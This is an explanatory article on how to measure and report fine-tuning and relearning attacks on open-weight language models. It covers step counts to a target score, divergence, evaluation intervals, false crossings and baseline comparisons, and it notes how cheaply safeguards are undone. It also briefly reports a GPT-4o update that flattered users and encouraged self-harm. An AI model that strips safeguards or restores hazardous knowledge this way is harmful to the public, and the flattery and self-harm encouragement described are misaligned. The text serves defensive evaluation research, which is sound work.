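# How to report relearning and fine-tuning attack experiments: thresholds, divergence, stopping rules and random seeds

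## What a fine-tuning attack experiment measures

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a released language model to bring back behaviour that its developer suppressed or removed. To test how well a safeguard holds, researchers train a safeguarded model on the kind of material the safeguard is meant to block. They record how many training steps it takes for the unwanted behaviour to return and how much of its general ability the model keeps. The headline result is usually the number of steps, which depends both on the safeguard and on choices the experimenter made beforehand: the score that counts as success, the speed of training, how often to measure and when to give up.

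### Open weights

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set by training and determine what text the model produces. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects safety. A company that runs a model on its own servers can place a filter between the user and the model, watch for misuse, and withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because this open-weight model had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written, and those copies remain on other people's machines. Anyone who runs a copy can also leave out the filter.

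When someone downloads a model, the only protections that come with it are those built into the weights, and anyone with a copy can change the weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites several studies in which a few harmful examples were enough to break a model's safety training. Attackers can also edit weights or internal activations without any training, and a count of training steps does not cover those attacks.

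A developer about to release weights therefore has to assess the range of modified models that others could make from them. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from fine-tuning attacks run before its release.

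They write that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this take more work. These experiments therefore measure how much a defence delays an attack, not just whether the attack succeeds. The number of training steps is only a rough measure of the time and money an attack requires. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

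### Refusal and ignorance

Developers try to build two different properties into a model's weights, refusal and ignorance. A model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous information but declines to give it. Developers try to produce ignorance by keeping the material out of the training data or by unlearning, which is further training before release meant to remove knowledge the model has already acquired. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing models under attack, makes the same distinction. Harmful fine-tuning trains a refusing model on harmful questions with compliant answers until it stops refusing, while a relearning attack trains an unlearned model until it recovers the missing knowledge.

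Harmful fine-tuning and relearning experiments measure success differently. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports both. The harmful fine-tuning experiment used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. Every ten steps, the model answered 64 test questions, and the score was the share of answers that a small classifier judged harmful. The relearning experiment used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, and the score was the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing among the four options scores about 25%. Both experiments set the target at 60%, but the two scores measure different things, so step counts are not comparable across the two experiments.

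In a relearning experiment, a model may reach the target by learning the material afresh rather than recovering it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) designed their attacks in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* to exclude this. In one, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels and related discussions, unlearned the same text, and then trained the model on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after relearning. The name appeared nowhere in the attack data, so it must have survived in the weights.

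The relearning test of Rosati and colleagues does not separate recovery of old knowledge from acquisition of new knowledge as cleanly. They trained on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested on 255 others from the same benchmark, so both sets cover the same field. The base model scored only 50.98% on the test questions before any unlearning. A run that passes 60% has therefore gone beyond what the original model could do, and its step count includes both recovery and new learning.

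### One experiment from start to finish

That relearning test is the running example because its appendix is fuller than most and its results table is dense enough to need explaining. The paper introduces a defence, SpecDef, and compares it with ten older ones. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large number α, such as 10,000. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in particular directions. SpecDef also inserts compensating layers so that the model's output stays the same. The training loss becomes so sensitive to changes in the weights that ordinary learning rates wreck the model, while rates small enough to be stable barely move the weights. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by adding layers to the model.

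**The defended model.** For the older defences, they downloaded models that earlier research teams had published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, because they did not trust their own re-implementations to be fair. One of these models was made with ELM, an unlearning method, and starts at 20.4% on WMDP-Bio, somewhat below chance. The caption of the results table lists its underlying model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the appendix on relearning lists it as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to another part of the appendix, the underlying model varies with what each defence's developers used, so anyone repeating the test would have to check each download.

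**The attack data.** Training proceeds in steps. At each step the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, takes a batch of examples, works out in which direction to move the weights so as to predict those examples better, and moves them a little:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, u_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $u_t$ is the update the optimiser computes from the batch, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. With 1,020 questions in batches of six, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 170 steps.

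**Optimiser and learning rate.** The optimiser is AdamW, the common default. Rosati and colleagues repeated the attack at five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They set the limits of this range by trial, as models never converged in the time allowed at lower rates and training became unstable at higher ones. The learning rate rises linearly during a warm-up over the first 10% of the planned steps, which is 51 steps if the plan is the full 510. Many of the attacks on older defences succeed at step 20, 30 or 40, so they would end before training reaches the learning rate in the column heading.

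**Measurement.** At intervals the experimenters pause and measure two things, the target task and the general state of the model. The target task is accuracy on the 255 held-out questions. For general state they use perplexity on 100 samples from WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each word or word fragment after reading those before it. Higher perplexity means worse prediction. Some such check is needed because crude training can push up a harmfulness score while ruining the model, and Hossain and colleagues likewise count a model as successfully tampered with only if its general capabilities are largely intact. As for the interval, Rosati and colleagues mention ten steps in connection with harmful fine-tuning and give no figure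 for relearning. The relearning results fit the same interval: wherever all three runs ended together, they ended at a multiple of ten.

A run ends when accuracy passes 60% or perplexity reaches double its starting value. Doubled perplexity counts as divergence, which counts in the defence's favour on the reasoning that an attacker has no use for a broken model. Otherwise, the run ends after 510 steps (three epochs).

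Each attack ran three times, each time with a different random seed for shuffling the training data. In the SpecDef runs, the seed also determined which five layers the defence modified, so the spread between those runs reflects variation in both the attack and the defence.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) formally defines an attack protocol as the choice of trainable parameters, optimiser, step-size rule and random sampling. It calls a guarantee "attack-relative" if it holds for one protocol and one threshold. A stronger guarantee would hold for every protocol in a stated family. By this definition, each of the five learning rates above is a separate protocol, so showing that a defence holds at one does not show that it holds at the other four.

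### Reading a cell

The results table has a row for each defence and a column for each learning rate. In the row for ELM, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, stands the entry

33 ± 5 (0.635 ± 0.004)

The 33 is the mean number of steps at which the three runs ended, here by passing 60%, and the 5 is the standard deviation. Since measurements came every ten steps, each run ended at a multiple of ten. Only 30, 30 and 40 fit the entry, with a mean of 33.3 and a standard deviation of 5.8. Rosati and colleagues evidently cut off decimals instead of rounding, since other cells give a mean of 46 where three multiples of ten could only give 46.7. So two attacks had succeeded by the third measurement and the other by the fourth.

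The number in brackets is the mean accuracy at the final step, 0.635, or about 162 of the 255 questions. The standard deviation of 0.004 is about one question. The runs stopped at the first measurement above 60%, so 0.635 is the mean accuracy at that point, not a measure of how much the attack can restore. Further training might well have raised it.

The same position in the table can hold quite different quantities:

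| Entry | Defence and learning rate | What the first number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 33 ± 5 (0.635 ± 0.004) | ELM, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps until accuracy passed 60% |
| 510 (0.468 ± 0.044) | RepNoise, 10⁻⁶ | The step cap; the runs ended short of the target |
| 10 (0.195 ± 0.065)‡ | SpecDef with α = 10,000, 10⁻⁶ | Steps until perplexity doubled |

The double dagger marks cells in which all three runs diverged, and a single dagger marks cells in which at least one did. SpecDef's value is only 10 because every attack had made the model collapse by the first measurement, so it does not show that SpecDef is the weakest of the three defences. In a cell with a single dagger, the mean may combine steps to success with steps to collapse. The bracketed accuracy usually helps to identify these cells, since a value well under 0.60 cannot come from three successful runs.

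### Why results from different papers do not line up

Other research teams summarise relearning without a step count. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) runs its attack on WMDP-Bio for 100 epochs and reports the highest accuracy reached, after smoothing over windows of ten epochs. Accuracy here is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct option, which is a finer measure than the share of correct answers and will not in general give the same figure. This protocol measures how much accuracy recovers given plenty of time, but not how quickly.

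*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a much shorter attack of 64 steps, on a set of questions about invented authors, with measurements after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. At each one the experimenters take $p_t$, the probability of the supposedly forgotten answers, and rescale it:

$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\mathrm{FT}} - p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the value just after unlearning and $p_{\mathrm{FT}}$ the value before it. A $y_t$ of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The reported result is the area under this curve divided by the number of intervals. Because the area runs over the index of the measurement and not over the step number, the stretch from step 32 to step 64 weighs no more than the stretch from step 0 to step 1, and the result leans heavily towards what happens in the first few steps. That may be a sensible choice, but nobody can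 convert an area of this kind into "33 steps", or into a maximum accuracy after 100 epochs, without going back to the individual runs.

Papers on defences against harmful fine-tuning have the same problem, and they also use different tests. Hossain and colleagues say the field is in a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. They tabulate which of six common tests were used to evaluate four well-known defences: TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks; Vaccine, which prepares the model for disturbances to its internal representations; RR, which disrupts the internal processing behind harmful answers; and LAT, which trains the model under adversarial changes to its internal activations.

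| Defence | BeaverTails (safety) | StrongREJECT (safety) | GPT-4 judge (safety) | MMLU (utility) | OpenLLM (utility) | SST2 (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Vaccine | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| RR | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| LAT | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The GPT-4 judge is a language model that grades the answers. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, OpenLLM is a set of standard benchmarks, and SST2 tests whether a model can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A row of "no" under safety means that the defence's evaluation used none of these three safety tests, though it may have used others. No two of the four defences share a safety test in this table. Only TAR and Vaccine share any test, and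 it measures general knowledge, so a reader cannot rank the four defences from their own papers. Hossain and colleagues addressed this by testing many models and defences with the same set of attacks and scores.

Papers that measure something like training effort still use different units. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and human effort among the measures in use. In their best-known comparison, they write that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples*, whereas outside red-teamers find that the best defences hold for only several hundred *steps*. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the comparison, give both sides in steps. Training for 300 steps uses 1,800 examples at the batch size of six that Rosati and colleagues used, and 19,200 at a batch size of 64. Part of the gap between what defenders claim and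 what outsiders find could therefore come from the difference in units, but nobody can tell how much unless both sides state their batch size.

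## Counting steps to a target score

The experimenter sees the score only at intervals, so a definition of the number of steps to the target has to refer to measurements. With a measurement every $k$ steps, the steps to threshold are

$$T_\tau = \min\{\,t \in \{k, 2k, 3k, \ldots\} : \hat{s}_t \geq \tau\,\}$$

where $\tau$ is the target score and $\hat{s}_t$ the score measured after $t$ steps. The hat marks an estimate, since the score comes from a limited set of test questions and another set would give a slightly different figure. Even the inequality sign can matter. Rosati and colleagues stop a run when accuracy exceeds 60%. On their 255 test questions, 153 correct answers make exactly 60%, so a run with 153 goes on and a run with 154 ends.

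### From relearn time to attack cost

The metric comes from research on removing training data from image classifiers. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, trained small networks on tasks such as recognising ten celebrities, then tried to make the networks forget either all the images of one person or 100 of them. They wanted to know whether the information had left the weights or only stopped affecting the output. In one test, they retrained the network on the removed images and counted the epochs until the loss fell to a fixed threshold. They called this count the re-learn time.

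The test revealed problems with methods that otherwise looked successful. One simple method trained the network to do worse on the images it was meant to forget. When the target was a whole person, the network misclassified all of that person's images, just as a network that had never seen them did. But it relearned them very quickly, which suggested that most of the information was still there. Networks treated with the methods that Golatkar and colleagues proposed took longer to relearn the images, closer to the time needed by the network that had never seen them.

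Later work changed both the unit and the target. Tran and Woo (2026) report in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* that some earlier studies measured relearning in seconds, which also depends on the hardware. The anamnesis index counts the training batches a network needs to come within a margin, typically 5% or 10%, of its original accuracy, and divides that number by the same count for a network trained without the forgotten data. The index uses a margin because some networks regain most of their accuracy almost at once and then take very long to regain the last few points.

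When researchers applied the idea to language models, they counted optimiser steps. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe relearning time as the number of fine-tuning steps needed to recover accuracy on the unlearned knowledge. They see two problems with this measure. First, a step count alone does not show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed, because there is no reliable baseline for how long learning it for the first time should take. Second, some defences slow down fine-tuning in general, which raises the count without removing any knowledge.

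Both objections concern the step count as evidence of what the weights contain. Deeb and Roger's list of evaluation methods gives relearning time a different purpose, which is to find out whether an attacker can make the model useful again at the unlearned task with little effort. Rosati and colleagues adopt that purpose and define the aim of a defence as increasing the number of steps that harmful fine-tuning takes. SpecDef removes no knowledge, so a long relearning time would be misleading for Golatkar's purpose, but it is the result that Rosati and colleagues want from a defence. A paper that reports a step count should therefore state whether the count is offered as evidence of removal or as a measure of the effort an attack takes.

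### Absolute and relative targets

An absolute target is a fixed score, such as 60% on WMDP-Bio. It suits a developer concerned about a particular level of ability, since a model at that level is equally dangerous wherever it started. But attacks on different models may have to raise the score by different amounts. In Rosati and colleagues' relearning table, the ELM model starts at 20.4% and a model made with SimNPO, another unlearning method, starts at 33.7%, so the attacks have to gain 39.6 and 26.3 percentage points respectively to reach 60%.

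Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that unequal starting scores could distort the comparison. They reply that attacks on all the older defences eventually reach the target, but this does not address how quickly they do so. Their figures are more reassuring, because starting distance evidently does not determine the ranking in this table, though it could in another. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ELM reaches the target after 33 steps and SimNPO after 63, although ELM starts further from it. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, Deep Ignorance takes the longest of the older defences, 126 steps, despite having the highest starting score, 40.8%. Its developers filtered hazardous material out of its training data, and it has a different base model from the rest.

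A relative target is a share of the score lost to unlearning, so recovery is measured as the gain since unlearning divided by that loss. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* applies the same rescaling to probabilities. If the original accuracy was 50.98%, the figure that Rosati and colleagues give for their base model, a target of 90% recovery corresponds to an accuracy of 47.9% for ELM and 49.3% for SimNPO. The absolute target of 60% accuracy corresponds to a recovery of 129% for ELM and 152% for SimNPO. An attack that restored exactly the original accuracy would therefore meet the relative target but miss the absolute one.

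Deeb and Roger use another relative measure, the recovery rate. They randomly split the unlearned facts into two groups, train the model on one group and test it on the other. The facts are independent, so training on some of them should not teach the model the rest. The recovery rate is the accuracy of the unlearned model after this training, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same training. For knowledge from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every tested unlearning method that left other abilities largely intact.

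The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% after the attack and the unlearned model scores 54%, on questions with four options. The recovery rate is 90%, but it drops to 83% if we first subtract the 25% expected from guessing from both scores. The difference grows as the unlearned model's accuracy falls. If that model only guessed, its recovery rate would be 42% without the correction and 0% with it.

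Relative targets also become unstable when the defence removed little. If unlearning lowered accuracy by five points on a 255-question test, the whole loss is about 13 questions, and "half recovered" depends on six or seven of them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* deals with unequal starting scores in another way. It separately attacks the model saved after each epoch of unlearning, then compares versions of the two methods with nearly the same accuracy before the attack. The attack still recovered less accuracy against the proposed method. This gives a cleaner comparison than any formula, but requires attacking every saved version instead of one per method. A simpler safeguard is to print the starting and original scores beside an absolute target, so that readers can work out the relative one.

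### The evaluation interval

If the score is measured every ten steps, a recorded value of 10 means that it reached the target somewhere between step 1 and step 10. A value of 20 means somewhere between steps 11 and 20, provided the score rises steadily and the measurement is accurate. This ten-step uncertainty hardly matters for a value of 510, but it matters a great deal for small values. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, Rosati and colleagues record 10 steps for undefended Llama-3.1-8B and 20 for ELM. The actual counts could be 10 and 11, an increase of a tenth, or 1 and 20, so these entries don't establish that ELM doubles the number of steps an attacker needs.

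The interval also hides differences between runs. ELM's 20 has no standard deviation because all three runs ended at the same measurement, but they could have crossed the target as much as nine steps apart. A blank or a zero for the standard deviation means that the runs agreed to within one interval.

Measuring more often slows the experiment. In the slowest harmful fine-tuning attack on undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the runs took 293 steps on average. At six examples a step, the attack used about 1,760 training examples, while checking every ten steps required about 1,900 generated answers, which are slow to produce. Rosati and colleagues say they scored the answers with a small classifier because a larger, more reliable one would have made the runs too long. Checking often with a less reliable classifier and checking rarely with a more reliable one are both defensible, as long as the paper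 states which it did.

Spacing measurements unevenly saves some of this effort. The 64-step attack in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* doubles the gap between measurements each time, so its error grows with the step count. A crossing recorded at step 64 could have happened anywhere from step 33 to step 64. An experimenter can also save the weights at every step and, once a run has crossed the target, search back through them by repeatedly halving the range. This locates a crossing within a ten-step interval in at most four more measurements, but it requires storing ten copies of the model.

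Long experiments usually have much wider gaps between measurements. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, trained models on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three epochs and measured them at 21 checkpoints. If these checkpoints were evenly spaced, they were about 1,300 training examples apart, or more than 200 steps at a batch size of six. That spacing is adequate for their purpose of studying how a defence holds up over a long attack, but it could not distinguish a defence that lasts 20 steps from one that lasts 150.

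### First and sustained crossings

A score can pass the target and then fall back. A first-crossing rule ends the run at the first measurement that meets the target, while a sustained-crossing rule requires the score to keep meeting it for some number of further measurements. Rosati and colleagues use the first-crossing rule, so readers can't tell from their results whether the score would have kept meeting the target.

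A good argument for the first-crossing rule is that an attacker can save the weights at any step and keep the best version, so it doesn't matter if further training would lower the score. But this assumes that the score at the crossing reflects the model's actual performance. If scores are noisy, an attacker or experimenter who picks the checkpoint with the best score will often pick one that was merely lucky. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), a study of unlearning in small image classifiers, recorded accuracy every ten steps but averaged it over the last 50 steps when comparing methods. Such averaging reduces the noise in the score, but it would also make the time of a crossing uncertain by several measurements.

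### What a step costs

Batch sizes differ widely between papers, and so does the amount of data in a step. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses batches of 4 examples, while Siddiqui and colleagues trained their image classifiers in batches of 128, so 100 steps cover 400 examples in one and 12,800 in the other. Counting examples instead of steps only partly solves the problem. A larger batch gives the optimiser a steadier direction, so training usually needs fewer steps, but the reduction is seldom proportional to the increase in batch size. A defence tested with small batches therefore tends to look stronger when training is measured in steps and weaker when it is measured in examples.

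Examples differ in length too. A multiple-choice question may run to 100 tokens (words or word fragments) and a document to several thousand. Tokens lead most directly to compute, through a common approximation for training all the weights of a model:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 33-step attack on ELM used about 200 questions. If each was 100 tokens long, the attack took some 20,000 tokens and, for a model with 8 billion weights, roughly 10¹⁵ operations. A current data-centre processor performs that many in seconds. The same tokens on a model with 70 billion weights would cost almost nine times as much, for an identical step count.

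To compare two step counts, even at the same batch size, a reader also needs to know which weights each attack trained. The relearning attack of Rosati and colleagues changed all the weights. The attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. A LoRA step needs less memory, so an attacker can run it on cheaper hardware, and it changes the model in fewer directions.

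Some attackers are limited mainly by data. Siddiqui and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to use as few of the forgotten examples as possible, and repeated their attack with 0, 10 and 100 of them, mixed with the ordinary training images that the model was allowed to keep. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images returned almost completely even with none, though the attack took about 3,900 steps (ten epochs on nearly 50,000 images at a batch size of 128). The number of forgotten examples needed matters most for an attacker without the dangerous material, while the number of steps matters most for one without much computing time.

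### False crossings

Rosati and colleagues drew the 64 test questions of their harmful fine-tuning experiment afresh for every measurement. To exceed 60%, the model has to give at least 39 harmful answers, since 38 out of 64 is 59.4%. Consider a model whose true rate of harmful answers is 50%, ten points short of the target. If each answer is harmful with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance of passing one check is

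$$P(X \geq 39) = \sum_{j=39}^{64} \binom{64}{j}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{64} \approx 0.052$$

One check is therefore fairly safe. But a run undergoes a check every ten steps and ends at the first pass. If the true rate stays at 50% for ten checks, the chance of at least one false crossing is

$$1 - (1 - 0.052)^{10} \approx 0.41$$

The chance of a false crossing over ten checks is about 0.6% at a true rate of 40% and 90% at a true rate of 55%. Missed crossings do less harm. A model with a true rate of 65% fails about one check in five, but it is tested again ten steps later, whereas a false pass ends the run.

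The errors therefore lower the recorded time, most of all when the score climbs slowly. Suppose the true rate rises by one point every ten steps. Of the runs still going when it reaches 50%, more than half will have stopped by the check at 55%, about 50 steps before the true crossing, and about nine in ten will have stopped before the rate reaches 60%. If the rate rises by ten points every ten steps, only about one run in twenty stops early. Because defences work by slowing the climb, a noisy test shortens the recorded step count more for a defended model than for an undefended one, and the experiment understates the defence's effect.

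An experimenter can reduce the error by using more questions, confirming a pass on a second sample, or requiring two passes in a row. The table gives the chance of a false crossing within ten checks under each rule, again for a score above 60%.

| Rule for ending the run | True rate 50% | True rate 55% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample of 64 | 41% | 90% | None beyond the ordinary check |
| One sample of 256 | 0.7% | 43% | Four times as many answers at every check |
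| A second sample of 64 after each pass, and both must pass | 2.6% | 35% | 64 more answers after each pass |
| Two consecutive checks must pass | 2.3% | 28% | Ten more training steps after a pass |

Of these, a larger sample requires the most extra answers, and it helps less near the target than one might expect. Quadrupling the number of questions only halves the sampling error. A model with a true rate of 55% is about as likely to pass by luck on 256 questions as a model with a true rate of 50% is on 64. Confirming a pass on a second sample takes few extra answers, because the second sample is needed only after a pass, which happens at one check in twenty when the true rate is 50%. Requiring two consecutive passes takes no extra answers at each check, but it delays the end of every successful run by at least ten steps. This adds a lot to the step count of a 30-step attack, unless the experimenter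 records the earlier pass as the crossing time.

Both confirmation rules also reject more genuine crossings. A model with a true rate of 65% passes a single check 79% of the time, but passes checks on two independent samples only 63% of the time. When the score is near the target, no rule for small samples can locate a crossing precisely. It is sensible to choose the rule before the attack starts and apply it to both defended and undefended models.

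The calculation depends on how the score was computed, which is unclear from the published figures. Rosati and colleagues describe it as the share of the 64 answers that the classifier judges harmful. Unless three such shares are all equal, their standard deviation is at least 0.007, yet the entry for the defence TAR at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is 0.615 ± 0.002. The table's caption calls the figure a harmfulness probability. Perhaps the experimenters averaged the classifier's probabilities instead of counting answers, or used a larger sample for the final score. If they averaged probabilities, the binomial figures above would overstate the noise, because such an average fluctuates less than a count.

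The relearning test has a different weakness. It uses the same 255 questions at every check, so repeated checks don't give the model more chances to reach the target by drawing an easier set. But if those questions happen to be easier than WMDP-Bio as a whole, every check overestimates the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and repeating the same questions can't reveal this. At 60% accuracy, the standard error with 255 questions is about three percentage points, and only adding questions can reduce it.

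### One crossing time and the whole curve

A graph of score against training steps shows every measurement from a run, whereas the steps to threshold give just the step at which the score reaches the target. A reader given only that number cannot see the shape of the curve before or after it, or work out the step count for a different target, such as 50% or 70%. A run that never reaches the target has no step count.

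An alternative to counting steps to a target score is to fix the amount of training and report the final score. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* trains each model on 50 documents from the unlearned material for five epochs, in batches of four, and reports the gain in accuracy on that material. If each document is one training example, this comes to about 63 steps, well below the stated cap of 500. This approach needs no target and gives a result for every model, including those that barely recover. The paper claims only that the results rank the models at this amount of training, and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them.

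That order may not hold for a longer attack. One model might climb to 55% within 20 steps and stay there, while another remains at 25% for 200 steps and then rises to 70%. After 63 steps, the second looks far safer. But if the target is 60%, the second reaches it soon after step 200 and the first never does. Neither measurement alone shows that the curves cross.

Tran and Woo use the whole curve. Their relearning convergence delay adds up, over the first $K$ steps of relearning, the distance between the model's error and the lowest error it could reach:

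$$\mathrm{RCD}^K = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(\Phi_t - \Phi^{*}\right)$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the error on the forgotten data after $t$ steps and $\Phi^{*}$ the error of a fully trained model. A larger total means slower relearning. They prove that the part left out by stopping at step $K$ shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows, but the proof applies to plain gradient descent under convexity assumptions that large neural networks do not satisfy.

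The total is less sensitive to one lucky measurement than a crossing time, and it needs no target. However, it can't distinguish a large, brief gap from a small, lasting one. A gap of 1.0 that lasts ten steps and a gap of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps both add 10 to the total. The total also depends on the starting point. The upper limit that Tran and Woo derive is the initial gap in loss multiplied by a measure of how hard the data are to learn, so an unlearning method can raise that limit just by making the model worse on the forgotten data before relearning starts. One of the two main components of their own method is designed to do this.

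Zloczower and colleagues publish curves instead of a single number. They plot harmfulness and general capability at each of their 21 checkpoints, for the defended model and the same model without the defence. In several of their runs, harmfulness rose only as capability fell. Counting only the steps to a harmfulness target would have made these runs look like ordinary successes for the attacker. Curves take more space than a table of step counts, and ranking the results still requires choosing where to read them. But if the measured scores are available in a data file, readers can apply their own target, confirmation rule or amount of training without repeating the attack.

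## The models a defended model is compared with

The number of steps an attack takes must be compared with the number for another model attacked in the same way to show whether a defence had any effect. Rosati and colleagues attacked a model defended with TAR at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and it reached 60% on WMDP-Bio after 66 steps on average. If the same model without TAR also took 66 steps, TAR did not slow the attack. If it took ten, TAR made the attack several times longer. A model that had never seen hazardous biology might also take 66 steps, in which case the attacker gained nothing from any knowledge that TAR left in the weights.

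| Reference model | What the comparison tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended model | How much longer the defence makes the attack | It usually starts much closer to the target |
| A model trained without the hazardous data | Whether the attack recovers old knowledge or teaches it for the first time | It may differ from the defended model in other ways too |
| A model retrained from scratch after removal of the data, with everything else unchanged | Whether the defended model behaves as if it had never seen the data | For a large model, the retraining costs too much |

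### Slow-down ratios

Dividing the steps needed for the defended model by those needed for the undefended one gives a slow-down ratio:

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{defended}}}{T_{\text{undefended}}}$$

The table shows this calculation for three older defences, using the 3 × 10⁻⁵ column of Rosati and colleagues' relearning results. RMU is an unlearning method that disturbs a model's internal activations when the input is hazardous text.

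| Model | Starting accuracy | Steps to 60% | Slow-down ratio | Range allowed by the ten-step interval | Accuracy points gained per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 10 | 1 | – | 1.3 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 20 | 2.3 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 23 | 1.7 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 6.7 | 5.8 to 67 | 0.5 |

The ranges are wide mainly because of the undefended model. Its true count could be anywhere from 1 to 10, and that tenfold uncertainty carries over to every ratio in the column. The lower ends of the ranges are more useful. TAR's three runs must have ended at steps 40, 70 and 90, the only multiples of ten that fit the published mean and standard deviation. Even if each run crossed the target nine steps before its last measurement, and the undefended model needed all ten steps, the attack on TAR took 5.8 times as many steps. Measuring the undefended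 model after each of its first ten steps would narrow all these ranges and require only nine extra checks per run.

The undefended model's result can also vary between experiments. Rosati and colleagues attacked an undefended model and the ELM model again at the same learning rate, as baselines for SpecDef, and recorded means of 16 and 33 steps instead of 10 and 20. ELM's ratio to the undefended model is still 2.0 within the second experiment, but taking one figure from each experiment gives 1.2 or 3.3. TAR's ratio falls from 6.7 to 4.0 when it is calculated with the second undefended result. The paper calls the undefended model Llama-3.1-8B in one table and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the other, so a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from chance or from a different model.

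### Starting accuracy

The undefended model starts at 48.2% and has to gain 11.8 points to reach the target. The ELM, RMU and TAR models start between 20.4% and 29.0% and have to gain 31 to 40 points, about three times as many. Some or all of the slow-down could therefore come from having more points to gain.

Rosati and colleagues reply that attacks on all the older defences reach the target anyway. This supports their conclusion that none of these defences stops a relearning attack, but it doesn't show how much of each ratio comes from starting accuracy. The order of the defended models doesn't show this either. TAR took longer than ELM even though ELM starts lower, so starting accuracy can't explain that difference. But it could still explain why all three defended models took longer than the undefended model.

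A better test compares how fast accuracy rose. The ELM model gained 46.7 points in 20 steps, and the undefended model gained 12.7 in ten, so accuracy rose almost twice as fast per step on the ELM model. But the learning rate was still warming up, and the rates of the first 20 steps add up to about 3.8 times those of the first ten. Since the ELM model gained 3.7 times as many points, the two models learned at about the same speed after adjusting for the learning rate. This suggests that ELM's ratio of 2.0 comes almost entirely from its lower starting accuracy.

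TAR still slows the attack under the same test. The TAR model gained 0.5 points per step, compared with 1.3 for the undefended model, even though many of the TAR model's steps used higher learning rates. TAR slowed the attack by a factor of about 2.6 measured by points per step, or 6.7 measured by steps to the target.

Points per step is a rough measure, because a point near the bottom of the scale may be easier to gain than one near the top. The ELM model starts below the 25% expected from guessing, so its first few points may only mean that it has begun to answer normally again. Its last 12 points are above 48.2%, the undefended model's starting score. With the full curve for each run, an experimenter could compare the two models over the same range by counting the ELM model's steps from 48.2% to 60%.

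Rosati and colleagues also applied SpecDef, their own defence, to a model with no unlearning, which therefore started with a much higher score, and found hardly any difference in resistance. With α at 10,000 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, all runs on both the unlearned and the ordinary model collapsed by step 10, with accuracy around 20%. Runs that collapse this early never get near the target, so their starting distance from it hardly matters. SpecDef's resistance therefore does not depend on a low starting score, but this result has no bearing on the ratios for ELM, RMU and TAR.

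### Relearning and learning afresh

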